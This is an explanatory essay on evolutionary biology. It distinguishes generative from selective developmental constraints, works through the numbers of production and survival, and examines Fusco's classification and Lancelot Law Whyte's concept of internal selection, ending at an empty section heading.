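# Generative and selective constraint, and the idea of internal selection

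## How can development limit what evolution produces?

*Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework* (Richardson and Chipman, 2003) defines a constraint as a factor that limits evolutionary change. A *generative constraint* is a limit or bias on which forms an organism's development produces. A *selective constraint* arises when development produces a form, but organisms that have it survive or reproduce poorly. Either can explain why a kind of animal or plant is never found, so its absence alone does not indicate which constraint is responsible. *Internal selection* is one proposed source of selective constraint. On this view, many embryos die because their own parts and processes fail to work together, largely regardless of their surroundings.

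### Two steps

Members of a population differ from one another, and some of these differences are heritable, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their parents in them. Parents pass them on mostly through genes. An organism's genes make up its *genotype*, and its *phenotype* is its observable form and functioning, such as the length of a bone or the speed of a heartbeat. Development connects the two, as cells divide, move, signal to one another and specialise until an egg has become an adult. Most new heritable differences begin as mutations, which are changes in DNA, but a mutation can alter the shape of a body only by altering how that body develops. A *variant* is an organism or embryo that differs heritably from the rest of its population.

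*Fitness* is, roughly, success at leaving offspring, which depends on surviving long enough to breed as well as on breeding. Natural selection occurs when heritable differences lead to differences in fitness. In Darwin's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes it, the struggle for existence favours variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce, and the bearers pass these on. The effect compounds quickly. If one version of a gene gains 50% on its rival in every generation, its frequency relative to that rival grows about 58-fold in ten generations (1.5 to the tenth power), by the arithmetic in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013). But selection can only spread a variant that already exists.

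For this reason, biologists commonly describe the evolution of phenotypes as a two-step process, as Fusco (2001) does in *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?* The first step is production, in which mutation, development and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction together create a set of variants. The second is sorting, which changes how common each variant is. Sorting includes natural selection, which is non-random, and *drift*, in which some organisms leave more offspring than others by chance, not because of their features. Fusco points out that sorting can eliminate a type but cannot introduce a new one.

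A form can go missing at either step. *The logic of monsters* (Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024) discusses a vertebrate example of each. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally occur, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. Pere Alberch, a Catalan biologist who studied such malformations in the 1980s, argued that adaptation to the environment could not explain the difference. He thought severe malformations were lethal, so selection could not have built up a pattern among them over the generations. The explanation, in his view, had to lie in how a vertebrate embryo forms its head and main axis. The other example concerns Sonic hedgehog, a signalling protein released by the notochord, a rod of tissue along the embryo's back. The protein helps to pattern the future spinal cord and the blocks of tissue beside it. Embryos with mutations that leave the signal too weak do arise, but they die before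 maturity, very likely in every environment.

The three-headed case is much less certain than the other. Nobody can observe that something never arises, and collectors of curiosities would have missed a three-headed embryo that died as a tiny cluster of cells. As Cao and colleagues note, the historical record includes only malformed animals that lived long enough for somebody to see them.

A generative constraint doesn't have to be absolute. Development may produce some forms rarely rather than never, and so produce others relatively more often. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* notes that development often turns random changes in DNA into non-random changes in the body, with plenty of variation in some directions and little in others. Fusco distinguishes universal constraints, which follow from physics and chemistry and could last forever, from local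 ones, which depend on how a particular group of organisms reproduces and develops. A lineage can in principle break a local constraint as its development changes.

### Why "constraint" became a central idea

For most of the twentieth century, embryology had little to do with evolutionary theory. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, traces the separation to the rise of Mendelian genetics, after which different researchers studied heredity and development. Evolutionary theory came to focus mainly on genes and selection, and many who used it fell into the habit of explaining each feature of an organism by its usefulness.

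Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, called this habit the adaptationist programme and attacked it. A biologist in its grip, as they described the procedure, breaks an organism into separate traits and explains each one as the best design for some function. If a trait turns out to be less than optimal, the biologist puts that down to a trade-off with some other trait, and selection still explains everything. They objected above all that no result could count against such an explanation, because when one adaptive story fails another takes its place. (They did not deny that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution. They said that it was.)

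The spandrels of the title are in St Mark's in Venice. A dome that rests on rounded arches necessarily leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches. The mosaicists filled these spaces so aptly that the spaces seem to have been built for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biological traits were also by-products. *Tyrannosaurus* surely used its tiny front legs for something, for example, but that use need not explain why the legs shrank. They probably shrank as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind limbs.

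Of their alternatives to adaptation, they thought developmental constraints "may hold the most powerful rein of all over possible evolutionary pathways". They supposed that early stages of development seldom change in evolution because the integration of organs into a working body is delicate, and small early errors accumulate until they disrupt it. Because this argument concerns embryos that arise and then go wrong, it describes what is now called a selective constraint.

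Alberch and others soon used the same phrase in a different sense. According to *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024), Gould and Lewontin meant a limit on the power of natural selection, whereas Alberch meant a limit on which variants development produces. The second sense poses the more radical challenge to adaptationism. Brigandt observes that if development cannot generate a variant, selection is irrelevant to it, however strongly selection would have favoured it. The variant's absence therefore cannot be explained by any disadvantage it would have had.

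Development makes evolutionary change possible as much as it limits it, yet its advocates settled on the word "constraint". Amundson, in *Why are developmental constraints “constraints”?*, attributes this choice to the dominant picture of the time, in which selection was the force that drove populations towards better adaptation. Because selection already had the productive role, the simplest way to add development was as resistance to that force. Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, likewise holds that biologists coined the concept to oppose the view that selection can do anything.

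*Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (1985), written by John Maynard Smith, Alberch and colleagues after a conference at Mountain Lake, gave the standard definition of a developmental constraint. It is "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limitation on their variability, that results from how the developmental system is built or how it works. A bias means that development produces some forms unusually often or unusually seldom, while a limitation restricts how far phenotypes vary at all. The definition doesn't mention survival, so on a strict reading it covers only generative constraints. However, biologists have since disagreed about where production ends, and have often counted the deaths of embryos as developmental constraints too.

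The paper is ambivalent about how much developmental constraints matter. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller point out that it grants these constraints an undoubted and significant role in evolution, but later recommends "extreme caution" before attributing an evolutionary trend to them.

The definition also has a difficulty, because a bias is a departure from something and it is hard to say what unbiased production would look like. In the 1980s, Alberch and others in effect imagined a space of geometrically possible forms and expected variation to fill it evenly, so that any clumping would be evidence of constraint. But Cao and colleagues argue that development is how a many-celled organism produces variants, and that no experiment could show what limbs would look like if limb development had no influence on them. This seems right, and it counts against saying how constrained development is in an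 absolute sense. It is a much weaker objection to comparisons, because we can still ask whether development produces one form more often than another, which is all the following calculation requires.

### Production times survival

Take a batch of embryos, and let *z* stand for some form that an embryo might have. Write *p(z)* for the probability that an embryo has form *z*, and *s(z)* for the probability that an embryo of that form survives to adulthood. An embryo becomes an adult of form *z* only if both things happen, so the chance of it is *p(z)* × *s(z)*. To get the share of that form among the adults, divide by the chance that an embryo of any form survives:

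share of *z* among adults = *p(z)* × *s(z)* ÷ (the sum of *p* × *s* over all forms)

The divisor is the same for every form. The shares are therefore proportional to *p(z)* × *s(z)*, production times survival.

This is standard population genetics with different labels. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* uses the same step for traits that vary continuously, such as size, weighting the distribution of the trait before selection by a fitness function *W(z)* and dividing by mean fitness. *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026) bases a family of models of longer-term change on this step. Fitness also includes mating success and fertility, so *s(z)* covers only selection through survival.

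No adult has a form if either *p(z)* or *s(z)* is zero. In the first case, no improvement in survival will change that, and in the second, it doesn't matter how often development produces the form. The formula also gives an exact meaning to Alberch's thought experiment of removing selection from a population that goes on reproducing. If every form survived equally well, *s* would cancel out and the adults would have the distribution *p*. Alberch asked whether they would then spread out evenly over the conceivable forms or stay in clumps with gaps between them, and he expected clumps.

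Now suppose that there are 1,000 embryos, and consider two unusual forms among them.

| | Embryos | Survival | Adults, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Form B | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Forms A and B are equally scarce among the adults. Development almost never produces A, although an A embryo has a decent chance of reaching adulthood, so the constraint that keeps A rare is generative. B embryos are common but nearly all of them die, so the constraint on B is selective.

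The difference shows up when survival or development changes. If B's survival rises to 50%, perhaps because a second mutation repairs whatever was killing the embryos, the same batch yields 50 adults of form B. Even if every A embryo survived, the average number of A adults would rise only from half to one. For A to reach 50 adults, development would have to change so that it produced A a hundred times as often. Producing B more often would do little, because even if all 1,000 embryos had form B, only about five would reach adulthood at its current survival rate.

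A biologist could not tell the two apart by counting adults, however many batches they inspected, and would have to look at the embryos. If the figures in the table are treated as chances for each embryo, any given embryo has a 0.05% chance of becoming an adult A (0.1% times 50%) and a 0.05% chance of becoming an adult B (10% times 0.5%). The two adult counts therefore follow the same distribution. About 61% of such batches will have no adult A, and about 61% will have no adult B.

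The calculation covers a single generation, and over many generations the two steps become harder to separate. Today's embryos come from parents that survived selection, so past selection has already influenced what development can now produce. Cao and colleagues use this point to argue against treating production and selection as rival explanations of the same pattern, since every pattern in evolution comes from long-running feedback between the two.

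Over longer periods, low production also delays a new form's first appearance. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated this delay. If a population produces an average of *m* individuals of the form per generation, the median wait for the first one is about 0.69/*m* generations (0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2). With 1,000 embryos per generation, a form that arises once in a thousand embryos will probably appear in the first generation. A form that arises once in a billion has a median wait of almost 700,000 generations, and higher fitness would not shorten it.

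They tested this on RNA, a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape. The sequence is the genotype and the shape is the phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and most sequences belong to a small minority of the shapes. One simulated population of 100 started from a shape that some 460 million different sequences produce, and ran for two billion generations. It found 4,933 of the other shapes that a single mutation could reach from those sequences, and missed 3,705. No single mutation could reach a further 2,580 shapes. So there is no sharp line between "never produced" and "produced too rarely to matter", even in this simple system, which has no cells or embryos and where the experimenter knows all the rules.

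Schaper and Louis then let populations evolve either of two fitter shapes, one that mutation produced often and one that it produced rarely. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was far fitter, because the rare one usually hadn't appeared yet.

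## Where does the production of a variant end and selection begin?

To multiply production by survival, a biologist must decide when production ends. An embryo takes days or months to become an adult, and many die on the way. If production lasts until the adult body is complete, development never finished producing the embryos that died. If it ends when the egg is fertilised, development did produce them, but they failed to survive. Biologists have used both conventions, often without saying which.

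### Eight types of constraint

The constraint classification of Richardson and Chipman (2003) has four generative and four selective types.

| Kind | Type | How it limits evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | Historical | The body form and patterning mechanisms that a lineage already has limit which developmental pathways are open to it |
| Generative | Developmental buffering | Feedback loops in development absorb genetic changes, which then have no effect on the phenotype |
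| Generative | Genetic | Mutation, recombination and the nature of the genetic system make some genotypes likelier to appear than others |
| Generative | Physical | Physical properties of the egg or embryo, its membranes and its surroundings limit or bias change during development |
| Selective | Horizontal | One pathway influences many developmental processes, so a change in it is likely to do harm |
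| Selective | Vertical | A change at an early stage can have many effects on later stages |
| Selective | Structural | Selection acts against forms that exceed the limits of physical law |
| Selective | Functional | Different systems of the body depend on one another, which limits how far its form can vary |

Several of these types are hard to place. Physics can impose either a physical constraint or a structural one. For example, oxygen may be unable to diffuse to the middle of a very thick embryo. If the inner cells stop dividing for lack of oxygen, so that no embryo ever gets that thick, the constraint is physical and therefore generative. If embryos do get that thick and then suffocate, it is structural and therefore selective, although the law of diffusion is the same. The functional type is also hard to place because its definition mentions only limited variability, not loss of survival.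 Systems that depend on one another might vary only together, in which case mismatched forms would be missing because development never made them.

A buffered mutation produces a new genotype but no new phenotype, which raises the question of what counts as a variant. *Evolution and Constraints on Variation* argues that any claim about a constraint depends on what is supposed to vary and on the range of times or conditions over which a biologist assesses the variation.

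Richardson and Chipman concede that "a clear distinction cannot always be drawn" between generative and selective constraints. In their scheme, selective constraints can limit survival during development as well as over the history of a lineage, so both kinds can operate in the same embryo.

*Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* uses the term "selective constraint" differently, following a scheme by Luis Acerenza in which it means a conflict between ecological pressures. For example, bright patches on a male guppy attract females but also make him easier for predators to see. This kind of constraint can hold even when the guppy develops normally.

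### Counting from the egg

Fusco offers a rule for separating the production of a variant from selection, and his argument starts with what evolves. He holds that the variants in evolution are whole courses of development, which he calls ontogenetic trajectories, rather than the adults or genes that biologists usually compare. He pictures a population as a bundle of these trajectories, each the path of one individual through a space of possible forms. Reproduction starts new paths, and some paths give rise to more new ones than others.

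On this picture, adulthood has no special status. A new path exists as soon as a new individual does, which in many animals means a fertilised egg and in some a bud or a fragment of the parent's body. Anything that changes the make-up of the bundle after that acts on paths that have already begun, so it is sorting. Sorting may be random, as when a falling stone crushes an egg, or non-random, as when a faulty gene stops a heart from forming. In both cases, the embryo was produced and then removed by sorting. Fusco sees no reason to treat early life as only a preparation for the organism that later faces the environment.

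He attributes the other convention partly to convenience. Most studies have used adults, and from that standpoint an embryo's early death limits which forms are produced, especially if the embryo would have died in any environment.

Fusco proposes the term *reproductive constraints* for limits on production in the narrow sense. These are biases that influence which courses of development begin at all, and they have two main sources. One is what parents pass on. The arrangement of genes on chromosomes affects which mutations and gene combinations arise. The structure of the egg also matters because, in most animals other than mammals, proteins and RNA that the mother stored there control how fast the first cells divide and where they lie. The other source is the network of interactions among genes and cells as the embryo develops. Fusco admits that knowledge of this second source was still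 speculative in 2001, but he points out that very different disturbances of fly and mouse embryos lead to a small set of similar defects.

The second source needs some care because the interactions among cells take place after fertilisation, and a fertilised egg has yet to form legs. If, because of these interactions, no egg ever starts to develop a certain kind of leg, the limit is still reproductive in Fusco's sense. The absence becomes a matter of sorting only when some embryo starts to develop that kind of leg and dies.

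### The fly that does not hatch

Fusco's example is a mutation in the fruit fly *Drosophila* that removes the whole Bithorax complex, a group of genes that give body segments their identity and help prevent legs from forming on the abdomen. The mutant embryo is normal from the head to the second segment of the thorax, which carries legs and wings in a normal fly. It then repeats that segment all the way to the rear, and it fails to hatch.

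Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 fertilised eggs lack the complex. A biologist who counts from the egg will record that development produced the variant 1% of the time and that none survived. A biologist who counts only adults will find no fly with legs on its abdomen and may record that development doesn't produce such flies. Multiplying the rate of production by the rate of survival gives zero in both records, but the zero is the survival rate in the first and the production rate in the second. Fusco says that the case fits both categories, because "internal selection" describes the cause of the event and "developmental constraint" its consequence.

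His rule assigns the case to selection. The rule is partly a decision about what to call a variant, because it counts the embryo, which existed, rather than the adult with abdominal legs, which never did. It still has a practical advantage, because the two records suggest different explanations of why no such adults exist, and only the record that starts at the egg includes the dead embryos that could show which explanation is right.

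The choice of starting point also matters at later stages. Suppose a variant makes up a tenth of an insect's eggs. Only 10% of its embryos hatch, compared with 90% of normal ones, and half the hatchlings of each kind reach adulthood.

| | Variant | Normal | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hatchlings | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Adults | 5 | 405 | 1.2% |

Counting from the eggs shows that selection cut the variant's share by almost nine tenths before hatching. A biologist who starts with the hatchlings will see no selection, because both kinds survive equally well from then on, and the variant will seem rare only because development seldom produces it.

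Fusco describes this as "selection constrains selection". Selection at an insect's first larval stage limits the variants available to selection at the second, selection at the second limits those available at the third, and so on. He accepts that the earlier deaths constrain the later stages, but he wants to avoid confusing them with a failure to produce variants.

His final classification shows where the confusion comes from.

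| Fusco's category | Traditional names |
|---|---|
| Reproductive constraints | Developmental constraints, if the term covers only biases in which courses of development begin |
| Random sorting | Drift among individuals, or contingency among populations |
| Non-random sorting that depends on the environment | Natural selection, or external selection |
| Non-random sorting that is largely independent of the environment | Internal selection, and also developmental constraints, if they result from such selection during development |

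The term "developmental constraints" appears in both the first row and the last. Fusco keeps the term "internal selection" for the last row, although he denies that an agent inside the organism does the selecting. Most of Richardson and Chipman's selective types would also go in the last row. Structural constraints might go in either of the last two rows, depending on whether the physical limit is equally severe wherever the organism lives.

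Biologists have not generally adopted this scheme. In *Development and Evolutionary Constraints in Animals*, Galis, Metz and van Alphen (2018) use "developmental constraint" for cases that Fusco would call sorting, in which a mutation disturbs so many processes at once that selection consistently removes it.

One case from Galis and colleagues shows how a supposed limit on production can turn out to be selection. Specialised animal cells don't divide, partly because a cell normally has only one *centrosome*. A dividing cell copies this structure and uses the two copies to pull its chromosomes apart accurately. In a cell that isn't dividing, the centrosome helps to build a cilium, a hair-like projection that receives signals. It can't do both jobs at once. Leo Buss proposed in 1987 that animals had inherited the limit of one centrosome from their single-celled ancestors, which sounds like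 a generative constraint. But Galis and colleagues point out that animal cells copy their centrosome in every cycle of division and occasionally make an extra one. The extra centrosome can leave a cell with the wrong number of chromosomes, and perhaps lead to cancer. They conclude that selection acts strongly against it.

The wider usage can also hide an open question: whether the missing variants never arise or arise and die. Embryos of related species often resemble one another most closely in the middle of development, a pattern called the hourglass. *Convergent occurrence of the developmental hourglass in plant and animal embryogenesis?* defines developmental constraints as the "non-production" of variants, but then explains them by the many variations that arise and are not viable. If such deaths keep the middle stage the same, biologists should be able to find them. *Embryonic lethality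 is not sufficient to explain hourglass-like conservation of vertebrate embryos* reports that deaths in the middle stage could not fully explain the pattern in three vertebrate species. Deaths after the embryonic period may still contribute, and so may a limit on which variants are produced.

### How past selection limits present production

Selection can also change what development produces, although this takes many generations. In a hypothetical mammal, some mutations lengthen only the front legs, some only the hind legs, and some all four. Animals with badly mismatched legs run slowly, and predators catch them. If a change in development links the growth of all four legs, parents with this change have fewer mismatched young, so the change may spread. Eventually, almost every mutation that affects the length of one pair of legs also affects the other. Development then produces few mismatched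 embryos, so they are rare even before selection acts on them.

Fusco describes this possibility in general terms. The way genes map onto traits may itself result from earlier selection among competing mappings. Once established, a mapping is a reproductive constraint because it limits which phenotypes can vary independently.

A constraint that past selection helped to create is still distinct from present selection, provided that production and survival are each indexed by generation. Let *p*ₜ(*z*) and *s*ₜ(*z*) be the production and survival of variant *z* in generation *t*. Survival in earlier generations helped to shape *p*ₜ, but the number of adults with variant *z* in generation *t* is still proportional to *p*ₜ(*z*) × *s*ₜ(*z*), and a low *p*ₜ has the same effect on that number whatever its history.

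Nor would the end of that selection lift the limit. If the predators disappeared tomorrow, mismatched animals would stay rare until development changed.

Fusco expects biologists to disagree about how many reproductive constraints began in this way. He argues that even if all of them did, selection during development would remain a separate process on a different time scale. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, a review of animal communication, favours a definition that specifies the time scale, in which a constraint limits what the individuals of a given generation can develop, while selection may erode or get around it over evolutionary time. A limit that is firm for a breeder working over twenty generations can therefore be unimportant for a lineage that lasts ten million years.

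### Can selection explain everything?

Shanahan (2008), in *Why Don't Zebras Have Machine Guns?*, argues that ordinary selection is the more parsimonious explanation of the effects that biologists attribute to non-selective constraints. On this view, constraints may be useful shorthand, but they are not an alternative set of causes. In an earlier talk of the same title, Shanahan (2004) made the more modest claim that selection can explain some of the constraints that biologists contrast with it.

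The modest claim is clearly right, and Gould and Lewontin's argument about early development is an example. Cao and colleagues recount a similar criticism by Reeve and Sherman, who found that selection maintains many of the critics' favourite examples of developmental constraints. Reeve and Sherman then redefined the term so that development constrains a phenotype when the alternatives have lower fitness because they would seriously disrupt the existing developmental programme. Cao and colleagues think that many constraints, perhaps most, work this way, but they reject this as a general definition because it leaves out forms that development cannot produce.

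Experiments also support the view that selection is mostly responsible for the traits we see. Breeders can quickly change many traits by selecting for them, so the variation must be available, and presumably selection keeps the traits at their usual values in nature. But this evidence mostly concerns one trait at a time. Salazar-Ciudad points out that a population may vary in limb length and in limb thickness without being able to produce a limb that is both very long and very thin. The few studies that have measured many traits together found variation in many directions but not in all.

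The stronger claim fails for forms that have never arisen. Selection favoured the rarer RNA shape in Schaper and Louis's simulations, so selection cannot explain that shape's absence.

A defender of the stronger claim could answer that past selection created the biases in production. That may often be true in animals, but it explains where a limit came from without removing it. It is also unlikely to explain every limit, since selection did not make the laws of physics. Appealing to parsimony doesn't help much either, because any explanation by selection already assumes that something produced the variants, so leaving production out does not reduce the number of causes. For this reason, *Typology now* treats constraints, which concern how heritable variation can arise, as complementary to selection, which acts afterwards on what has arisen.

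A dispute about toes shows how generative and selective constraint can both apply to the same limb. Alberch wanted to know why frogs that lose toes in evolution tend to lose the first, while salamanders lose those on the other side of the foot. Frietson Galis and others objected that five toes persist because mutations that change the number have harmful side effects. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller see this as a clash between the two senses of "constraint". Selection against side effects might explain why the number of toes rarely changes, but it would not explain which toe is lost first when the number does change. Alberch sought that explanation in the order in which the toes form.

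### Constrained compared with what?

The other objection starts from the difficulty of saying what unbiased production would look like. Salazar-Ciudad rejects the word "constraint" because it seems to assume what he calls the *isotropic expectation*, that every trait can vary in every direction with equal probability. Few biologists have stated this expectation openly, but he thinks anyone who holds that selection alone decides the direction of evolution is logically committed to it, because a population can only evolve in the direction selection favours if it contains variation in that direction.

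Salazar-Ciudad's main argument is that no known kind of development could meet the expectation. He simulated a flat sheet of cells, identical except that those along one edge release a chemical signal that spreads and weakens with distance. Each cell contracts at the top in proportion to the signal it receives, so the sheet bends, most sharply near the edge. He then varied the strengths of these interactions, as mutations might. This changed only how much the sheet curved overall and how quickly the curvature fell off with distance from the edge. A sheet that bends more sharply further in would require many mutations of a rarer kind, which rebuild the network of interactions.

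It would be odd to say that the network *prevents* the second shape. Without the network the sheet would stay flat, so the network isn't restricting variation that would otherwise occur. Nobody can list all the shapes that this sheet fails to make, so Salazar-Ciudad argues that biologists should ask why a form is missing only if there was some reason to expect it. He would replace talk of constraints with talk of the *variational properties* of a developmental system, meaning the set of forms it produces when the strengths of its interactions or the environment change.

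His example of a well-founded question is David Raup's work on mollusc shells in the 1960s. Raup used a simple mathematical model of shell growth to work out which shapes were possible, and then asked why some of them do not occur in nature. His reason for expecting those shapes came from development itself. If the model is right, development can make the missing shells, so something else must explain their absence.

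This is a persuasive objection to the word, but it does little to weaken the distinction between production and selection. Salazar-Ciudad keeps that distinction, and drawing it requires only a comparison of how often different forms arise.

One could also keep the word "constraint" and choose a better baseline. Several accounts, including one by Schwenk and Wagner, hold that constraint is relative, so anyone using the term has to say what it is relative to. Richardson and Chipman treat a claim about constraint as a claim about how often a particular evolutionary change occurs. They compare its observed frequency with an expected one, which they derive from how the change is distributed across the evolutionary tree and from the selection pressures associated with it. Their test case is the number of bones in the fingers and toes of reptiles, birds and mammals. By this measure, a change might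 count as constrained in one group of animals but not in another.

The comparison is only as reliable as its estimate of selection, which may be poor, particularly for extinct animals. It also relies largely on species whose members survived, so it cannot by itself show whether embryos rarely develop extra finger bones or develop them and then die.

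## What did Lancelot Law Whyte mean by internal selection?

Lancelot Law Whyte was a Scottish physicist and philosopher of science. In October 1960, he suggested in a short note in *Science* that selection also happens inside the organism. He expanded the note into a paper in 1964 and a short book in 1965, both titled *Internal Factors in Evolution*. At the time, most biologists explained evolution by the *synthetic theory*, which combines Darwinian selection with Mendelian genetics. In both works, Whyte accepted this theory but considered it incomplete because it did not explain how a mutation alters a developing body. He expected such an explanation to show that the structure of organisms limits the directions in which they can evolve.

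### Two kinds of selection

In his paper, Whyte distinguishes *developmental selection* from *adaptive selection*. Adaptive selection is Darwinian: phenotypes compete, and those that reproduce most efficiently in a given environment become more common. The criterion for developmental selection is "compatibility with the internal structure and processes of the system", so a mutation fails if the organism carrying it cannot coordinate its own growth.

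Whyte also used "developmental selection" for the result of this process, a restriction on the directions evolution could take. In *Selección interna*, a philosophical study of Whyte's idea, Caponi (2008) finds the same two senses in Whyte's book. One describes what happens to a single organism, and the other a pattern in the history of a lineage. In the book, Whyte came to prefer "internal selection" because it made the contrast with external selection clearer.

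A comparison from the Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl, which Riegler (2008), in *Natural or Internal Selection?*, quotes, conveys the idea well. A car company would be in trouble if it relied only on its customers to find out whether the engine was properly fitted. Most badly assembled cars never reach a customer, so sales figures do not include them. Likewise, an embryo whose heart and blood vessels don't connect never competes with other adults for food or mates. (The comparison has a limit, since nobody inspects an embryo. It simply stops developing.)

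Whyte expected most developmental selection to occur very early, around the first cell divisions, but he called it internal because of its criterion, not its timing. According to Caponi, Whyte's book also includes mutations that kill an animal later, before maturity, or leave it sterile.

The paper sets out the differences between the two at length. These are the main ones.

| | Developmental selection | Adaptive selection |
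|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Coordinated replication and development | Competitive and reproductive efficiency in an environment |
| Where it operates | Within one organism, usually early in life | Among the members of a population |
| Outcome | All or none: the organism develops or it fails | Statistical: some types become more common over generations |
| Role of the surroundings | Can lead to change even if they stay constant | Leads to change as the surroundings change |
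| What it preserves | Stable replication and internal coordination, even in a clumsy animal | Useful features such as speed, strength or better sense organs |

The contrast between one individual and many competitors is mainly about the evidence a biologist needs. A biologist can find out whether a mutant fly can build a working gut by watching that one fly develop, but finding out whether large flies do better than small ones requires comparing how many offspring each kind leaves. In a passage that Caponi quotes from the book, Whyte likens internal selection to a Saint Peter who judges each candidate without comparing it to the others.

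The contrast between all-or-none and statistical outcomes is less sharp than it looks in the table. A mutation can disrupt development in most, but not all, of the embryos that carry it, so a biologist has to count many embryos to detect the effect. Whyte recognised that deaths in development change the make-up of a population. He called the population figures "statistical book-keeping", a record of failures whose causes lay inside individual organisms.

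Whyte also tied adaptive selection too closely to competition. In a harsh 1965 review of the book, the biologist Robert Hillman objected that Whyte had misdescribed the theory he was criticising. Hillman's example was penicillin resistance, which has no importance for evolution until something in the environment puts the microbes under stress. This stress need not be competition between individuals. The drug can kill a susceptible bacterium whether or not a resistant one lives next to it, so a death that involves no competitor can still have an external cause.

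That leaves the criterion, coordination as against reproductive efficiency, to carry most of the distinction. It depends on what Whyte meant by coordination.

### The coordinative conditions

Whyte used the term *coordinative conditions* for the rules of order that any organism's parts and processes must satisfy for it to develop, maintain itself and reproduce in some suitable environment. He assumed that biologists could discover these rules and state them mathematically. Each species would satisfy them in its own way, and evolution would be a change from one way to another.

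Caponi compares Whyte's idea with a principle of the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, who wrote in 1812 that all the parts of an organised being correspond to one another and work towards a common end. Cuvier had in mind the working body, but Whyte cared most about how the body forms, and in his book he insists that the conditions also govern how one stage of development leads to the next.

Whyte described the conditions as strong, meaning that they impose a good deal of order, but they do not fix everything. He quoted the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who had pointed out that any mutation would be grossly harmful in a completely integrated organism. Since some mutations do little harm, the conditions must leave some features free to vary. An organism also needs to satisfy the conditions only to within a threshold.

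He argued that selection could not have produced the conditions. If life was possible only once they were met, they must have held before there were any organisms to compete. They might therefore explain things that biologists usually attribute to past adaptation. His example was that genes with related functions tend to lie close together on a chromosome. He also thought that some neutral features, such as the number of petals on a flower, might follow directly from structural conditions in the genome.

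The argument works only for conditions that every organism must meet. A frog's particular way of meeting them is a product of its evolutionary history, and adaptive selection may have shaped much of it. Gene arrangements and petal numbers differ between species, so conditions shared by all organisms cannot explain them alone.

Whyte also left open whether there was one set of coordinative conditions or a hierarchy of them, and whether they described an order that stays the same through life or a process that creates order. He could give no example of a condition written out as mathematics, so the term was a name for something he hoped biologists would find.

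### A mutation as a new solution

Whyte explained how the conditions would restrict evolution by comparing an organism to a solution of an equation. One equation can have many solutions, and a species corresponds to one of them. A successful mutation moves the organism to another solution. The new solution must satisfy the same equation and be close enough to the old one for the organism to survive the transition.

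To illustrate these two requirements, suppose that two features of development, *x* and *y*, must satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 25. The solutions form a circle of radius 5. An organism at *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 is on the circle, since 9 + 16 = 25.

- A mutation that changes only *x*, from 3 to 4, gives 16 + 16 = 32. The organism no longer satisfies the equation, and it fails.
- A mutation that changes *x* to 4 and *y* to 3 gives 16 + 9 = 25. The new solution is about 1.4 units away, so the organism may survive the change.
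- A mutation that changes *x* to −3 and *y* to −4 also gives 25, but the new solution is 10 units away, on the far side of the circle. On Whyte's account the change is too great to succeed in one step.

A lineage might still reach the far side through many small steps around the circle. The threshold helps by letting one feature change slightly before the other catches up. But if wide gaps separated clusters of solutions, the lineage might never cross them. According to Caponi, the book concludes from this that the coordinative conditions might explain why some types of body had to evolve before others.

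Whyte called the rules about permissible changes "selection rules", the phrase physicists use for the rules governing which changes of state an atom can readily undergo. He described the analogy as useful but "probably incorrect", and noted that an organism is an open system, which exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. He offered no way to measure the distance between two solutions, and without one nobody can tell which changes are too large.

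Whyte's analogy covers two ways a distant solution could be out of reach. Either no single mutation produces it, which is a generative constraint, or a mutation does produce it but the embryo dies partway through the change, which is a selective constraint.

### What Whyte put together

Whyte listed four influences on evolution: the genome's effect on which mutations occur, selection of mutations during the first few cell divisions, selection of the embryo while it is still protected, and selection of the exposed organism by its environment. Only the last is adaptive selection. He deliberately grouped the other three as developmental selection, because biologists could separate them "only with difficulty" and all three depended on the organism's internal order.

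In Whyte's account, internal factors could either steer chemical disturbances in the DNA towards certain mutations or select among undirected mutations. In the terms used earlier, the first affects production, *p(z)*, and the second affects survival, *s(z)*.

The book makes the same combination in its list of three mechanisms, which Caponi reports. An unsuitable arrangement of molecules might revert to the original, change into a different one that satisfies the coordinative conditions, or be eliminated by the organism's death. Caponi compares the first two to DNA repair, in which a cell corrects damage to its DNA and sometimes leaves a new sequence in place of the old one. He argues that neither is strictly selection, because they only help determine which variants selection acts on.

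For instance, suppose damage affects the DNA of 100 cells that will each become an egg. Repair restores the original sequence in 60 of them, leaves a new sequence that works in another 30, and leaves a new sequence that does not work in the last 10. If all 100 become fertilised eggs, 60 will be ordinary, 30 will be viable variants and 10 will die as embryos. Whyte would say that internal selection had dealt with all 100 disturbances. But only 40 variants ever existed, because the 60 repaired cells never gave rise to one, and selection removed 10 of those 40.

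Caponi is right that calling both repair and the deaths of embryos "internal selection" hides a difference. Repair changes how many variants arise, while the deaths of embryos change how many survive.

In 1964 the grouping was easier to defend, because nobody could read an embryo's DNA to find out which mutations had arisen and been lost. But it also reflects Whyte's choice to ask whether a cause lay inside or outside the organism, not whether it acted before or after a variant existed. Cao and colleagues warn that these two divisions do not match, in response to Alberch, who linked internal order with development and natural selection with the environment. Some selection has internal causes, so a cause inside the organism can act after a variant exists.

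### Where the idea came from

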